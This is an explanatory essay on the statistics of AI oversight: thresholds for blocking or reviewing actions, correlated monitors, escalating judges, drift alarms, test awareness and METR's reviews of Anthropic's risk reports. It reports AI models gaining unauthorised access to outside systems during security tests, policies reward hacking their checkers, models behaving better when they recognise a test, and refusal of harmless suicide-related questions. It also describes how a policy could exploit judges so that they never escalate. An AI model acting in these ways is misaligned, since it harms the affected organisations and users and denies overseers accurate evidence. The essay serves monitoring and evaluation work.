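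Let p be the probability that an action is bad, M the cost of letting a bad action through, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. The two are equal at the break-even probability, and blocking is cheaper above it:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm takes 10 minutes of an engineer's time and a miss takes 990 minutes, the break-even probability of harm is 10/1,000, or 1%. The overseer should then block an action that is 98% likely to be harmless, because its 2% chance of harm is above that threshold.

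Most monitors give a score instead of a probability, so the overseer also needs the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, to convert the score into a probability. If the base rate is 0.1%, a score has to be about ten times as common among bad actions as among harmless ones to raise the probability to 1%. If the base rate is 0.01%, it has to be about a hundred times as common.

Often there is a third option, which is to review the action more closely. Suppose a review takes 4 minutes and always gets the right answer. Allowing the action loses less time on average than reviewing it if 990p is less than 4, which means p is below 0.4%. Blocking it loses less time than reviewing it if 10(1 − p) is less than 4, which means p is above 60%. If p is between these thresholds, the action should go to review.

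Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a threshold near one extreme in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company wants its classifiers to catch almost every attempt to get help with biological weapons. This produces so many false positives that biologists joke about the restrictions and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

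### When bad cases are rare

Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 90% of the bad tasks and 2% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so only 4.3% of its flags are correct. The overseer could add a second monitor with the same error rates and count a task as flagged only if both monitors flag it.

| | Bad tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
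|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Two monitors, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

With the costs above, a flag from one monitor justifies a review, and flags from two independent monitors justify blocking the task outright. If the monitors share half of their false alarms, two flags justify only a review. If a single monitor doesn't flag a task, the task has a 0.01% chance of being bad and can go ahead.

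A monitor whose flags are nearly always wrong can still be worth running. Reviewing all 2,088 flags from the single monitor would take 139 hours, whereas the 90 bad tasks would have taken up 1,485 hours.

If no reviewer is available, the overseer must choose between blocking a task when one monitor flags it and blocking only when both do. Requiring the second flag removes false alarms but also lets through nine bad tasks that the first monitor caught. The table shows the total loss under each rule, counting a false alarm as 1.

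| Rule | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Block on one monitor's flag | 2,098 | 2,998 | 11,998 |
| Block if both flag, independent errors | 230 | 1,940 | 19,040 |
| Block if both flag, half the false alarms shared | 1,189 | 2,899 | 19,999 |

Two monitors that share false alarms are worse than no monitor when a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake would do very serious harm, the overseer should act on the first flag without waiting for the second. Two language models may well share many false alarms, since the nine judges in Kohli's panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A record of network traffic, or a test that runs the code, is less likely to have the same errors as a language model.

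Real cases can be much rarer than one in a thousand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. To look for more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

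An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company left out of the search because it hadn't realised those runs had internet access, so a lower threshold would not have found it.

### Escalating uncertain cases

Reviewing every flag is wasteful if a check that costs less can settle the easy ones. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a system that predicts which of two answers most people would prefer. It starts with a judge model that is cheap to run and passes a case to a stronger one only when the first isn't confident. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

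The method needs a good measure of confidence, and the judges' own confidence figures were much too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompted each judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example preferences, and averaged the probabilities it gave. On pairs of summaries, this cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4.

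The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, say 10%. The software then sets the confidence threshold using a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the disagreements among the cases the judge would decide and calculates an upper limit on the true rate, at 90% confidence. If the judge would decide 200 cases and disagree with people on 12, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the software can try a lower threshold. If the judge would then decide 300 cases and disagree on 24, the observed rate is 8% but the upper limit is just over 10%, so the software keeps the previous threshold.

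This procedure guarantees that the judges meet the target on the cases they decide, except for a 10% risk that an unlucky calibration sample makes the threshold too lax. Jung and colleagues checked the guarantee on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges, in that order.

| | Summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
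| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Cases decided | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Share of those decided by GPT-4-turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |
| Splits that met the target if GPT-4-turbo decided every case | 0% | 0% |

Simply trusting GPT-4-turbo on summaries whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of splits. Escalation can also save money. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena and one prompt per judge, it cost about a fifth as much as sending everything to GPT-4, not counting the cost of having people decide the remaining 22% of cases.

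The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases resemble the ones the system will face, and that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. To test the first assumption, Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on answers from some models and evaluated it on answers from others, and it still met its targets in over 90% of splits. But none of those models had been trained against the judges. A policy that has learned an exploit can produce answers on which a judge is confident and wrong, and the system would never escalate those answers.

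The guarantee is also an average over all decided cases, which is too weak when bad cases are rare. In the example with 100,000 tasks, a monitor that clears everything is right 99.9% of the time. An overseer needs a separate limit on the share of bad tasks that the system clears, calibrated on bad tasks. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 1% takes about 300 bad tasks, none of which the system clears.

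Human review was also less reliable on the cases that needed it, which were those the judges left undecided. On average, 81.5% of people agreed with the majority on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the others.

### Noticing that a signal has drifted

Thresholds and guarantees stop working when the error rates change. Repeating the audit is the most direct way to detect this, but a single repeat can easily miss a small change. If a verifier's measured false positive rate rises from 10% to 14% between two audits of 384 bad outputs each, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance.

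Between audits, a developer can watch the gap between the training score and the held-out check. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on logic puzzles in which the checker evaluated only the predicted labels, and the policy learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them. The training reward and the true reward began to separate around step 250, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points out of 10.

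A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small deviations that would not be convincing one at a time. In the running example, the gap between the pass rates on the training tests and on the held-out tests starts at about 1 percentage point. Suppose the developer wants to know if it rises to 5. The alarm subtracts the midpoint, 3, from each new gap and adds the result to a running sum, which can't go below zero:

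$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + \text{gap} - 3)$$

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 10.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

The alarm sounds at checkpoint 8. If each gap comes from 200 programs and the held-out tests are nearly perfect, the gap's standard error is about 2.5 points, so a rule triggered by a single reading three standard errors above normal (about 8.5) would not have reacted yet. With these settings, the cumulative sum takes about six readings on average to detect a lasting rise from 1 point to 5, while the single-reading rule takes about 13. The cumulative sum gives a false alarm roughly once in 2,400 readings. If the policy learned the default-value trick between two checkpoints, the gap would jump from 1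 point to 29 and the alarm would sound at once.

When it does, the developer should pause training on the signal, or send decisions that depended on it to human review, and label a fresh sample of outputs. The labels show whether the training tests have become too easy to pass, the held-out tests have become faulty, or the tasks have changed. The sum was last at zero at checkpoint 2, so the drift probably began soon afterwards. The developer can reasonably restart training from checkpoint 2 after repairing the tests, and should recheck anything the signal has approved since then. The old error rates are no longer safe to use, because a correction based on the wrong rates can reverse a comparison between two models. The developer should keep the held-out tests out of the reward so that they can detect the next drift.

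None of this helps if nobody monitors the signal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Sending a few known-bad cases through the live system every day takes little effort and can catch a monitor that has stopped responding.

### Tests that the model recognises

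A test can also mislead when the model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness, so the model's good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

A model that gets better at recognising tests can appear to be better behaved. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of relevant situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model behaves no better in real use. Test recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean result. If a model commits no violations in 300 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its violation rate. But if it recognised 240 of those tests, only 60 were informative, and the limit is 5%.

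The number of tests in which a model mentions being tested is only a lower bound on the number it recognises, because it can recognise a test without saying so. Comparing test results with a random sample of transcripts from real use is more informative, though serious violations may be too rare to appear in the sample.

The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a model that takes real systems for part of a test may attack them. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

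Even a model that never recognises a test can get a misleading score if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company pointed out in November that a model could do well on a refusal-based test by declining every question about suicide, including those from people who need help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. It also recommends testing whole conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

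### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic had to rely on evidence of this kind to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend). It rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" previously. The argument combines the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment would probably have come to light, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

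METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

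One can accept the conclusion and still doubt the method. A "low" result, like a model's silence about its violations, is weak evidence if the assessment would often miss the problem. If the assessment would report "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 70% of cases where it is high, a "low" result reduces a 10% chance of high risk only to 7.6%. METR questions how often the assessment would miss a high risk, and test awareness makes that harder to estimate. METR's March 2026 review of an earlier sabotage report raised the same problem, and Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

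In a May 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, METR had also accepted a conclusion without accepting Anthropic's evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. But arguments from limited capability need fresh evidence for each stronger model, and the August report warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

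The October review was a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more access. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion report estimated that AI had very roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of development. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the companion report's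 conclusions and replied, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data behind it. McCandlish said that data could help competitors.
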